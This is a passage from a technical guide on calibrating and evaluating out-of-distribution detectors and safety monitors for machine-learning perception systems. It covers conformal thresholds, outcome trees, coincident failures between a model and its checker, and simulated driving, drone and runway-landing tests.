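| A cost for each kind of mistake | The costs share a unit, and the designer has a good estimate of the OOD share |
| Shares of familiar and OOD inputs accepted | The costs have different units, such as delays and injuries, or the OOD share is unknown or changes |
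| Share of familiar inputs accepted, and purity | The designer knows the OOD share, and later steps can tolerate only a certain proportion of OOD inputs |
| Share of familiar inputs accepted, and a relative weight for errors and accepted OOD inputs | The OOD share is unknown, and the designer can't justify a fixed limit on accepted OOD inputs |
| Share of all inputs rejected, and the same relative weight | The fallback has limited capacity, such as one remote operator |

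The fourth row is the version in *SCOD*, and the last is the version Narasimhan and colleagues used in their experiments. They show how to convert a limit on rejections into values for c_in and c_out, but their appendix swaps the two names used in the main text, so anyone who copies the formulas should check which cost each name refers to.

Limits on rates can be impossible to meet, which is useful to learn before building the system. Franc and colleagues showed this with an artificial problem in which familiar inputs came from three overlapping bell curves and OOD inputs clustered at the centre of one of them. The system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD ones. A score based only on expected error couldn't meet both limits. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7%, and the best combination of the two scores reduced this to 13.3%. Both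 had an AUROC of 0.88, so the difference didn't show in AUROC.

The benefit was much smaller on real photographs. In one test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the error rate among accepted familiar images was 0.68% with confidence alone and 0.65% with confidence plus nearest-neighbour distance.

### Calibrating a threshold on held-out data

Engineers can set a threshold for a particular false-alarm rate using only inputs that the system should accept. They score a sample that was not used to train the model or the detector, sort the scores and place the threshold so that the share of scores above it equals the chosen rate. Training inputs are unsuitable because the detector often scores them as less unusual than new inputs from the same source.

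The sample must match the specification. If the specification counts a flag as false whenever the model was right, the sample should contain inputs the model got right, including unusual ones. A threshold set on typical training-like images would control a different rate.

The miss rate can't be estimated from familiar data. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that familiar data are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but that weighing false alarms against misses requires OOD data. For example, no one could have predicted from the familiar data that ODIN would miss far more house numbers than Tiny ImageNet pictures at the same threshold.

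Engineers often tune a detector on whatever OOD collection is available, even though it may not resemble the inputs the system will receive. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that performance can vary significantly with the choice of collection. A designer with several collections should check the miss rate on each, since an average can hide a kind of input that the detector nearly always misses.

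### Conformal calibration

A threshold from a finite sample is itself uncertain. Conformal calibration takes the sample size into account and works with any score, including a combined one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain it in terms of a p-value for each new input. When higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the formula is

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

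where n is the number of calibration inputs. The detector flags x if u(x) is at most α, the permitted false-alarm rate. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply the method to OOD detectors, but one of their formulas has the inequality reversed. A program that followed it literally would flag the most familiar inputs.

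With 999 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the detector flags any input that scores above the 50th highest calibration score. If a new familiar input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50 and being flagged. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. A detector that returned random numbers would meet it while missing 95% of OOD inputs.

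Since u(x) can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1), a low false-alarm rate requires a large calibration sample. Calibrating one of the shuttle's detectors to one false alarm per million images would take at least 999,999 images, or about 28 hours of driving.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have collected, but they have only one. The true false-alarm rate varies from sample to sample, following a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 inputs, the rate usually lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and it exceeds 5% for nearly half of all samples. Novello and colleagues checked the formula with 53 separate samples of 10,000 house-number images, and the rates they measured closely matched the predicted distribution.

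Engineers who need more certainty can use a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with a chosen probability. For 999 inputs, α = 5% and a probability of 90%, it moves the threshold from the 50th highest score to the 41st. The detector then misses more OOD inputs. This guarantee applies to a single target rate chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues give a version that holds for every threshold at once, so engineers can compare thresholds on the calibration data before choosing one.

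Using one calibration sample for many inputs also links their errors. If the sample happens to have too few high scores, every new input looks slightly more unusual than it is. This matters when a system pools weak evidence from many images to decide whether conditions have changed. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs. The test raised false alarms 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

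### What breaks the guarantee

Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability: the calibration inputs and the new familiar input must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Several common practices do not:

- **Calibrating in one season and operating in another.** Images from June don't show how ordinary roads score in December.
- **Treating video frames as separate inputs.** Ten images from one second of driving are nearly identical, so 28 hours of video hold far less information than a million unrelated images.
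- **Adjusting the detector after seeing the calibration scores.** The calibration inputs then influence the score in a way that new inputs don't.
- **Cleaning the sample by hand.** If someone removes blurred images from the sample but the camera still produces them, the detector will raise more false alarms than planned.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the guarantee is "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". Even an unnoticed shift can have a large effect. In the experiments of *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on training data had a false-alarm rate 1.94 times the intended one, so a target of 5% would become 9.7%. The features of familiar test images had a different spread from those of training images, and correcting for a change in their average didn't help.

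Recalibrating on recent inputs is risky because some of them may be OOD. The same paper studies detectors that add inputs to their own reference data after classifying them as familiar or unfamiliar. Each wrong addition can make further wrong additions more likely, and in some designs the error rate jumps once the share of OOD inputs passes a critical level. The paper's solution is to require, for each addition, evidence that doesn't depend on earlier additions.

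### A threshold for low sun

Engineers can also use conformal calibration to limit misses if they have a sample of the inputs the detector should flag. Sinha and colleagues did this with recorded faults in the aircraft simulation. The hospital shuttle's designers could do the same for low sun, where the detector is allowed to miss at most 1 in 20 of the images in which the model overlooks a person.

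Suppose the designers have 99 recorded oversights from separate encounters, each with a brightness score. If the detector flags every image that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest oversight, a new oversight from the same source has a 5% chance of going unflagged. The fifth-lowest score is 3.0. But this threshold causes 12 needless stops in a month of ordinary recordings, and the specification allows only four. Raising the threshold to 3.6 cuts the stops to four but misses about 1 in 8 oversights.

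No threshold on this score meets both limits. The designers could look for a better score, or respond to the flag with something less disruptive than a stop, which would make more false alarms tolerable. They could also train the vision model on more images with low sun. If that lowered the oversight rate to 2%, the specification would allow the detector to miss 1 in 8 oversights, and the threshold of 3.6 might be acceptable. They would have to confirm this on newly collected oversights, because those that remained after training could be harder to detect.

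## Calculating how detector errors affect the whole system

The detector's threshold sets how often it flags familiar and OOD inputs. How often the whole system gives a wrong answer also depends on the model, the fallback, and whether the detector misses the same inputs that the model gets wrong. Designers can calculate the combined effect by listing every path an input can take through the system.

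### The outcome tree

The paths form a tree with four branching points:

1. The input is familiar or OOD.
2. The model's answer is right or wrong.
3. The detector flags the input or accepts it.
4. If the detector flags it, the fallback's answer is right or wrong.

The system errs if the model is wrong and the detector accepts the input, or if the detector flags the input and the fallback is wrong. Its error rate is therefore

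P(system wrong) = P(model wrong and accepted) + P(flagged) × P(fallback wrong | flagged)

A hypothetical classifier receives 10,000 inputs, 200 of which are OOD. The OOD inputs show familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, so the classifier can still be right about them. It errs on 3% of familiar inputs and 50% of OOD inputs. The detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and 90% of OOD inputs. For now, we assume that the classifier's errors and the detector's flags are independent within each group, so the detector is equally likely to flag errors and correct answers. The table gives the expected counts.

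| Input | Model's answer | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | 475.3 | 9,030.7 |
| Familiar | Wrong | 14.7 | 279.3 |
| OOD | Right | 90 | 10 |
| OOD | Wrong | 90 | 10 |
| Total | | 670 | 9,330 |

Without a detector, the system makes 394 errors. With one, it makes about 289 errors on the inputs it accepts and sends 670 inputs to the fallback. Only 27% of those 670 are OOD, even though the detector catches 90% of OOD inputs, because familiar inputs are 49 times as common.

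A fallback that is always right would leave the total at 289 errors. If it errs on 5% of flagged inputs, it adds 34 errors, for a total of 323. At an error rate of about 15.6%, the system makes as many errors as the model would alone, and at 20% it makes more, with 423.

The figure of 15.6% is the model's own error rate on the flagged inputs, 104.7 out of 670. In general,

errors avoided = P(flagged) × [P(model wrong | flagged) − P(fallback wrong | flagged)]

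The fallback has to make fewer errors than the model on flagged inputs, and testing it on ordinary inputs can't establish whether it does. Suppose a fallback errs on 2% of familiar inputs and 55% of OOD inputs. Its error rate on all 10,000 inputs would be 3.1%, compared with 3.9% for the model. But on the flagged inputs it would make about 109 errors, compared with 105 for the model, so adding this detector and fallback would make the system slightly worse.

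The break-even rate also falls when OOD inputs are rarer. With 20 OOD inputs in 10,000 instead of 200, the detector flags 517 inputs, and the model is wrong on 24 of them. The fallback must then err on less than 4.6% of flagged inputs to do better than the model.

The tree also shows where more work would help. Of the 289 accepted errors, 279 are on familiar inputs. A detector that caught every OOD input would remove only the other ten, while reducing the model's error rate on familiar inputs from 3% to 2% would remove 93. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an OOD input does 50 times as much harm as one on a familiar input, removing those ten would prevent more harm.

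### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for comparing monitors. In the simplest case, each input counts separately and every model error is equally hazardous:

- **Safety gain** is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong and the detector flags. In the example it is 1.05%.
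- **Residual hazard** is the share that the model gets wrong and the detector accepts, here 2.89%.
- **Availability cost** is the share that the model gets right and the detector flags, here 5.65%.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the model alone, 3.94% in the example. Dividing the safety gain by that total gives the share of errors the detector catches, about 27%.

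In the example, a benchmark that counted only missed OOD inputs would measure the remaining hazard as 20 inputs, or 0.2% of the total, when the true figure is 14 times as high.

The simple versions also assume that a flag removes the hazard completely. The general definitions drop this assumption by scoring what happens after each input. A safety return R^S measures how safe the resulting situations are, and a mission return R^M measures how much useful work the system does:

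- Safety gain = average of R^S(with detector) − R^S(without detector)
- Residual hazard = average of R^S(with a perfect model) − R^S(with detector)
- Availability cost = average of R^M(without detector) − R^M(with detector)

These definitions can include the fallback's errors. If the fallback errs on 5% of flagged inputs, the safety gain in the example falls from 1.05% to 0.71% and the residual hazard rises to 3.23%. The safety gain is negative when flags cause more harm than they prevent, which can happen when a drone's monitor rejects a good landing place.

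Returns can also weight errors differently. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car that reads a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit is in more danger than one that reads a 30 km/h limit as 20 km/h. But designers can rarely predict everything that follows from an input, so they have to approximate the returns, and a different approximation can change how good a detector looks.

### When the detector misses the model's errors

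The figure of 289 accepted errors depends on assuming that the detector's flags and the model's errors are independent. The detector flags 490 familiar inputs and the model gets 294 familiar inputs wrong, so the flags could cover all of those errors or none of them. The model could also get all 20 of the OOD inputs that the detector misses wrong, or all of them right.

| Relation between flags and errors | Accepted familiar errors | Accepted OOD errors | Total |
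|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags every error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags and errors are independent within each group | 279 | 10 | 289 |
| Every missed OOD input is an error, and no familiar error is flagged | 294 | 20 | 314 |

The model's error rates and the detector's flag rates are the same in all three rows. A designer who knows only these rates can't tell whether the system will accept no errors or 314. In the last row, the fallback's break-even error rate drops from 15.6% to 11.9%. The number of accepted OOD errors also doubles, which matters a great deal if those are the errors that could kill someone.

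Software engineers have studied the same problem in systems where a checker looks for mistakes made by a primary component. The checker's coverage is the share of the primary component's failures that it catches. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) argue that coverage is no easier to predict when the checker seems unlikely to make the same mistakes as the component it checks. Checkers give this impression because they are usually simpler than the component and do a different job. Popov and Strigini observed that engineers readily trust checkers, but distrust claims that two separately written programs will fail independently.

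Their model treats the primary as a random draw from all the versions its developers might have produced, since nobody knows exactly which faults it contains. θ(x) is the chance that such a version fails on input x, and C(x) is the chance that the checker catches the failure. Averaging over the inputs the system receives gives

P(undetected failure) = E[θ(x) × (1 − C(x))] = E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C)

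The covariance, Cov(θ, C), is positive if the checker tends to do better on inputs where the primary fails more often, and negative if it tends to do worse there. Suppose the classifier's familiar and OOD groups are the only two kinds of input. E[θ] is 3.94% and E[C] is 6.7%, so the averages alone give an estimate of 368 undetected errors in 10,000 inputs. Including the covariance removes 78 of them, bringing the number back to 289.

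The covariance helps here because the detector flags mostly OOD inputs, on which the model often errs. Within a group, though, the detector may miss the inputs on which the model is most likely to err. Popov and Strigini stress that the sign of the covariance is generally unknown, so ignoring the covariance gives neither a safe upper limit nor a safe lower one.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini use a program that computes y = sin(x) to show how a checker can miss errors. For positive x, the checker raises an alarm if y is greater than 1 or noticeably greater than x. It catches some answers that are too high but none that are slightly too low. If a programmer rewrites the program so that its answers err low instead of high, the same checker's coverage falls to zero.

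Improving the primary model can therefore make the whole system worse. Suppose retraining the classifier from the worked example cuts its error rate on OOD inputs from 50% to 10% but raises it on familiar inputs from 3% to 3.4%. On its own, the classifier makes 353 errors instead of 394. But the detector was already catching most of the OOD errors that retraining removed, and it accepts most of the new errors on familiar inputs, so the number of accepted errors rises from 289 to 319.

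Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this kind of reversal in simulated driving, where further training could make the controller safer but the monitored vehicle less safe. According to Popov and Strigini, this cannot happen if the new version fixes some failures without introducing any others. Retraining a neural network seldom guarantees that, so the designers have to test the detector again with the new model.

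### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

If a model and a second component each fail once in 1,000 inputs, they will usually fail together more often than once in a million, even when separate teams build them. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one component suggests that the input was hard and that the other component is more likely to fail too.

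Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two components fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each component's overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000. But even though the components fail independently on any particular input, both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 1 in 10,000 of all inputs and 100 times the multiplied rate.

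Building components differently from one another is still worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. A designer can also learn little about a particular system from the average benefit.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication does work. Their analysis grew out of the protection system for the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which had a complex channel with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either channel could shut the reactor down. If p_A is the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B is the chance that the simple channel contains any design fault at all, then

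P(both channels fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't change between demands, so a hard demand can't make a fault more likely. The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that a faulty simple channel would fail whenever the complex one did.

The formula isn't useful for a typical OOD detector, whose designers already know that it misses some inputs. In that case p_B is 1, and the upper limit is the failure rate of the model alone. The formula could be useful for a simple fixed rule, such as the hospital shuttle's check that it is still on the campus roads, because engineers might be able to show that the software for such a rule has no faults.

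Even a monitor with no faults can check for the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. In May 1997 the aircraft stalled and did roll that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. It had worked as specified, but its designers had assumed that such a reading could not be real.

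### How shared parts make failures coincide

A detector and a model can fail together because they share a sensor, features, training data or a mistaken requirement. Dirt on a lens can hide a person from the model and also make the image look like plain road to the detector. If both are trained on a set with many washed-out images, the detector learns to treat such images as familiar, even if the model never learns to find people in them.

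An experiment by Guerin and colleagues allows a comparison between shared and separate features. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and built two detectors with the same algorithm, one using the classifier's features and the other using features from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. They altered the brightness of test images, and the classifier was wrong on about 32% of the images in the evaluation.

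The detector that used the classifier's features flagged 23% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, so it did no better than flagging images at random. The detector that used separate features flagged 49% of the images and caught 57% of the errors, which is only slightly better than random, and it rejected many more correct answers.

This result comes from only one small network, and both detectors were trained on the same photographs. It still supports Zimmermann and colleagues' argument for adding features from an outside model, since a network's own features can look normal when its answer is wrong. But separate features don't fully solve the problem, because detectors that didn't use the lesion classifier at all also had trouble with marks of certain colours.

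The connections between components can undermine independence too. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London flamed out because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain how the fault escaped notice:

1. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier sent the commands.
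2. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps.
3. A separate device measured the fuel level and could warn that it was low.
4. The warning computer ignored this device unless both fuel computers had failed.

The low-fuel monitor was separate, but the rule for using its warning relied on the same faulty judgement about which computers were healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably added the rule to avoid false alarms. A designer could make a similar mistake with an OOD detector by ignoring its flags whenever the model's confidence is high.

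Their formula for a monitored system has a separate term for shared parts:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

M is the rate of failures caused by shared parts, F is the model's failure rate from other causes, and P is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. If M is one failure per 10,000 hours, improving the monitor cannot bring the calculated limit on the system's failure rate below that. To get below it, designers have to add a second sensor or remove the shared part.

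### Measuring how often both fail

Designers need a test set on which they can count joint failures directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write and check software, recommends estimating a coincident-failure ratio from cases with known flaws. A simple version of this ratio divides the number of joint failures by the number expected if the failures were independent. For the classifier's 200 OOD inputs, the expected number of cases in which the classifier errs and the detector misses the input is 10. If there are actually 20 such cases, the ratio is 2.

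Small tests give uncertain ratios. If two components fail independently, a test with 200 OOD inputs would usually produce between 4 and 16 joint failures by chance. A count of 20 would be good evidence of dependence, but a count of 14 would not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends giving a confidence interval, with a separate one for each class of fault because two components can be independent on one class and closely linked on another. It also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

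Artificial faults make joint failures easier to collect, but the results may not carry over to real use. Popov and Strigini write that engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, and the checker's coverage should stay the same as long as the mix of radiation does. They contrast this with software, where the bugs that engineers insert may be nothing like the bugs already there. Tests that add blur or noise to images may have the same problem, because a detector may detect artificial noise much more easily than the effects of a scratched lens.

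*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that a reliability figure calculated by assuming independence looks just as reassuring when the assumption is false. If nobody measures the dependence, the calculation will not reveal the problem.

### Errors accumulate over repeated decisions

A detector in a vehicle makes many decisions a second, so even a small error rate can have a large effect. If it raises a false alarm with probability α on each of n independent decisions, then

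P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)^n

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 decisions is 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate must be about 0.05%. Littlewood and Rushby therefore measure false alarms per unit of time. A monitor can raise a false alarm at any moment, so making real hazards rarer doesn't reduce the risk of one.

Consecutive images are rarely independent. If 100 images consist of ten groups of ten nearly identical ones, and the detector gives every image in a group the same result, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 9.6%. The average is still one false alarm per 100 images, but false alarms come in groups of ten.

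A system can be far more likely to miss an object entirely when the detector's errors are correlated across images. Suppose an unfamiliar object stays in view for ten images, the detector misses it in 10% of images, and one flag is enough to stop the vehicle. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the object in all ten images is one in ten billion. If a single cause, such as glare, makes the detector miss the object in either all ten images or none, the chance is 10%. Designers should therefore measure how often the detector misses an object for an entire encounter.

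A common way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after the detector flags two images in a row. If the images are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance of two consecutive false alarms anywhere in 100 images is about 1%. If the images come in groups of ten identical ones, the rule hardly helps, because a false alarm on one image repeats on the next. The rule also delays every response by one image.

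Accepted model errors accumulate in the same way. Without a detector, the classifier in the worked example has a 98% chance of making at least one error in 100 independent inputs. Adding the detector, with a fallback that never makes errors, only lowers this chance to 95%. The detector therefore helps very little if a single error makes the whole system fail. It helps more if each error causes a small, separate loss, because it reduces the total loss by about a quarter.

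### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario and colleagues applied the safety measures to a model that locates a runway in images from an approaching aircraft. The images came from LARD, a dataset for detecting runways during landing. Dario and colleagues used only its synthetic images, which its creators had generated with Google Earth Studio. After discarding the training images outside their ODD, they split the rest so that no runway appeared in both the training set and the validation set. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

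The model was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or drew its outline too inaccurately. Three monitors checked each image in series:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits for a normal approach.
2. The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges, and flagged extreme values.
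3. The out-of-model-scope monitor used box abstraction on the model's last layer, with boxes built only from correct detections in training.

The model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Model errors among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
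| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so. They caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41%. Among the images they accepted, the model's error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

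Most of the selectivity came from the out-of-model-scope monitor. The other two monitors flagged errors only slightly more often than chance, though the specification may still require the ODD monitor.

Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because their combined safety gain (0.097) nearly matches the sum of their separate gains (0.127). If each monitor had caught errors independently of the others, the combined gain would have been about 0.102, so the monitors overlapped slightly more than independent ones would. Combining them does increase the safety gain, but there is no sign in these figures that each monitor tends to catch errors the others miss.

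The experiment also had no fallback and counted every flagged error as a removed hazard. By the rule from the outcome tree, the three monitors would improve the system only if a fallback erred on fewer than 24% of the flagged images.

### The same monitors on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then added five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor couldn't detect these changes because the aircraft's position stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows five of the fifteen conditions, with percentages calculated from the published results.

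| Corruption | Model errors | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct answers it rejected | Errors caught by out-of-model-scope monitor | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
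| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The out-of-model-scope monitor had been the most selective on ordinary images, but the ranking reversed, and the OOD monitor now caught far more errors in most conditions. Under strong noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected nearly half of the model's correct answers but only 6% of its errors.

A likely reason is that this monitor examines only the objects that the model detects. If noise makes the model miss the runway completely, the monitor may have nothing to check, so the model's failure causes the monitor to fail too, and coverage is lowest when it is most needed. The monitor did better with brightness, covering more as the images got brighter, so averaging over all the corruptions would hide the problem with noise.

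In six of the fifteen conditions, the OOD monitor left no measurable residual hazard, but only by rejecting nearly every image. With light noise, the model was still right 68% of the time, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those correct answers. In light fog, the monitor rejected a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice. They also conclude that monitors that reduce availability this much are not ready for safety-critical use.

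## Testing the detector inside the system

The runway experiments scored one image at a time, so they can't show how a whole landing approach would have ended. In 2022, Guerin and colleagues scored each monitor both by single predictions and by what happened to the car or drone. The monitors looked much better when scored by single predictions.

### Fifty-three simulated drives

The car drove along a city street in CARLA, a driving simulator. After a few seconds, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A neural network ran on each camera image to detect pedestrians, and the car braked if the network detected one inside a danger zone ahead.

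The monitor flagged images with too little contrast, which could mean fog or a blurred camera, and objects that appeared suddenly in front of the car, because they might not be real. Any flag stopped the car. Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image damage, such as smoke, sun flare, rain and noise, most at several strengths. Each run lasted 220 images.

| Measure | Scored by image | Scored by drive |
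|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks much better when scored by image than when scored by drive. The network was wrong on 24.7% of the images, and the monitor caught about three quarters of these errors while needlessly flagging only 6.5% of all images. Without the monitor, 8 of the 53 drives (15%) ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, but the car lost 80% of its driving time.

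Availability fell so far because a stop ended the drive. A false alarm on image 44 counts as one lost image in the first column, but in the second column it loses the remaining 176 of the 220 images. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 6.5% of images, the first would come around the 15th image on average.

The share of errors caught is also a poor predictor of accidents, since most errors do no harm. A network can overlook a pedestrian in fifty images while the car is far away, and if a monitor flags them, all fifty count as caught errors. Whether there is an accident depends on the last few images taken while the car can still stop.

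These figures come from one street scene, and eight accidents are too few to estimate precisely what share was prevented. The two checks were simpler than most OOD detectors. Guerin and colleagues assumed that the car stopped instantly and never started again, so a system that could resume driving would lose less time.

### A drone that runs out of landing sites

Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone that had lost track of its position and had to land in a city. A neural network labelled each pixel of a low-resolution image with a class such as road, building, tree or low vegetation. The drone looked for circular areas without roads or buildings and chose the least hazardous. The monitor checked these candidate sites again at full resolution and rejected any in which it found a forbidden pixel. If no site was left, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was.

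The test used 420 images, made up of 70 aerial photographs and five altered versions of each. Scoring by candidate site gave a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. Scoring by the place where the drone would have landed gave a safety gain of only 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212.

The difference comes from safe sites that the monitor rejected by mistake. Suppose the drone is above a road, and the network has found two good sites. If the monitor wrongly rejects both, the drone parachutes onto the road, where it could kill someone. The candidate-by-candidate score records no error, because it counts only unsafe sites that the monitor accepted. A false alarm in this system can therefore be a safety failure, whereas in an ordinary benchmark it reduces availability.

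The scores 0.805 and 0.108 are on different scales, so comparing them directly somewhat overstates the fall. The first pair of figures adds up to 1, so these appear to be shares of the unsafe sites, while the second pair adds up to 0.320. As a share of the hazard present without the monitor, the gain fell from 81% to 34%.

### Running the same scenario several times

A simulator can repeat a scenario exactly, so designers can change one component and compare the outcomes. Four versions of each run are useful:

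- the monitored model alone;
- the model with the detector, routing rule and fallback;
- a perfect model, which takes the true positions of objects from the simulator;
- the model with a detector that flags images at random, as often as the real one does.

The first three give the safety gain, the residual hazard and the loss of availability. The random detector shows how much of the safety gain comes from stopping more often, since a shuttle that stands still half the time will have fewer accidents whatever its detector measures.

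Designers can also override the detector's flag. They can force a flag when a person is 8 metres ahead to test the hospital shuttle's routing rule and fallback hundreds of times without waiting for the detector to react. They can suppress a flag during glare to see what happens after a missed detection and whether another safeguard intervenes.

Tests on stored images are useful for finding weaknesses early, but their results tend to be optimistic. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes a study by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. Recorded images also don't change in response to the system's actions. If the shuttle would have braked at the tenth image, the eleventh still shows the view from a shuttle that didn't brake.

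A simulator's images and physics, however, differ from those of the real world, so the shuttle's designers would repeat some of the runs on a closed road with dummies. There they must record everything and label it afterwards.

Timing needs its own test. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on detectors report how long the calculation takes, and even fewer consider the worst case. The shuttle has 0.9 seconds from a flag to the start of braking. An average delay of 0.2 seconds would not show that it meets this limit if the computer occasionally took 1.5 seconds.

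### Choosing the test inputs

The test inputs should include every hazard in the specification, and also inputs that the detector should accept.

| Kind of input | Example for the shuttle | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Far OOD | The inside of a garage, after someone has knocked the camera out of position | Whether the detector works at all |
| Near OOD | A porter pushing a bed | New content that resembles familiar content |
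| Familiar object, unusual appearance | A nurse in a full protective suit | Known classes outside the range seen in training |
| Weather and light | Low sun, fog, a wet road at dusk | Changed appearance, at several strengths |
| Sensor fault | Dead pixels, shifted rows, a frozen image | Damage inside the camera or its software |
| Harmless change | A repainted building | Needless stops |
| Ordinary input | A clear morning with people on the road | False alarms, and errors on familiar inputs |

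A high score on far OOD inputs is weak evidence that a detector will catch near ones. Hodge and colleagues describe the gap between the two as an open problem. If 90% of the OOD test images are far, a detector can miss every near one and still catch 90% overall. Designers should therefore report results for each kind separately.

Hodge and colleagues use a ground robot to show why the test should include harmless changes. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should keep working in one with black ceilings, since the colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions, but many neural networks become uncertain there.

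Researchers usually build tests for new classes either by combining two datasets that share no classes or by training the model on some classes of one dataset and keeping the others for the test. Combined datasets often also differ in camera, resolution and background, so a detector can pass by picking up these differences without recognising new content. Splitting one dataset avoids this, but the designers must then make sure that the withheld classes were absent from training.

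To test a detector on weather and sensor faults, engineers mostly alter existing images. This lets them control precisely how severe the damage is, but at least some of the test images should come from real fog or a faulty camera. Conditions also occur together, so the test needs to include combinations of them. For example, a detector might notice a hospital bed in clear weather but miss it in fog.

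Generative models can produce inputs that would be dangerous or expensive to collect, such as a child running in front of the shuttle. Hodge and colleagues warn that these models start from existing data and can repeat the gaps and biases in it. Synthetic images are therefore good for finding failures but weak evidence that none remain.

### Novelty that the developers haven't seen

Every choice during development fits the detector a little more closely to the examples the developers use. They may pick a score because it detects hospital beds, adjust its threshold on wheelchairs and retrain the detector after it misses a delivery robot. A test on those objects then measures how well the developers solved the problems they knew about.

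To estimate how well the detector handles unexpected inputs, someone outside the development team should choose several kinds of novelty and keep them secret until the final test. The kind of object or condition has to be new, so new photographs of beds aren't enough. For the shuttle, the secret set might contain a person on crutches with a large dog, an inflatable decoration across the road and images from a camera with a cracked lens.

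A kind of anomaly kept secret from the developers can test how the detector handles the unexpected only once. If the detector misses a cracked lens and the developers fix the detector, a second test on cracked lenses shows whether the fix worked, but the testers need a new kind of anomaly to test it on something unexpected again.

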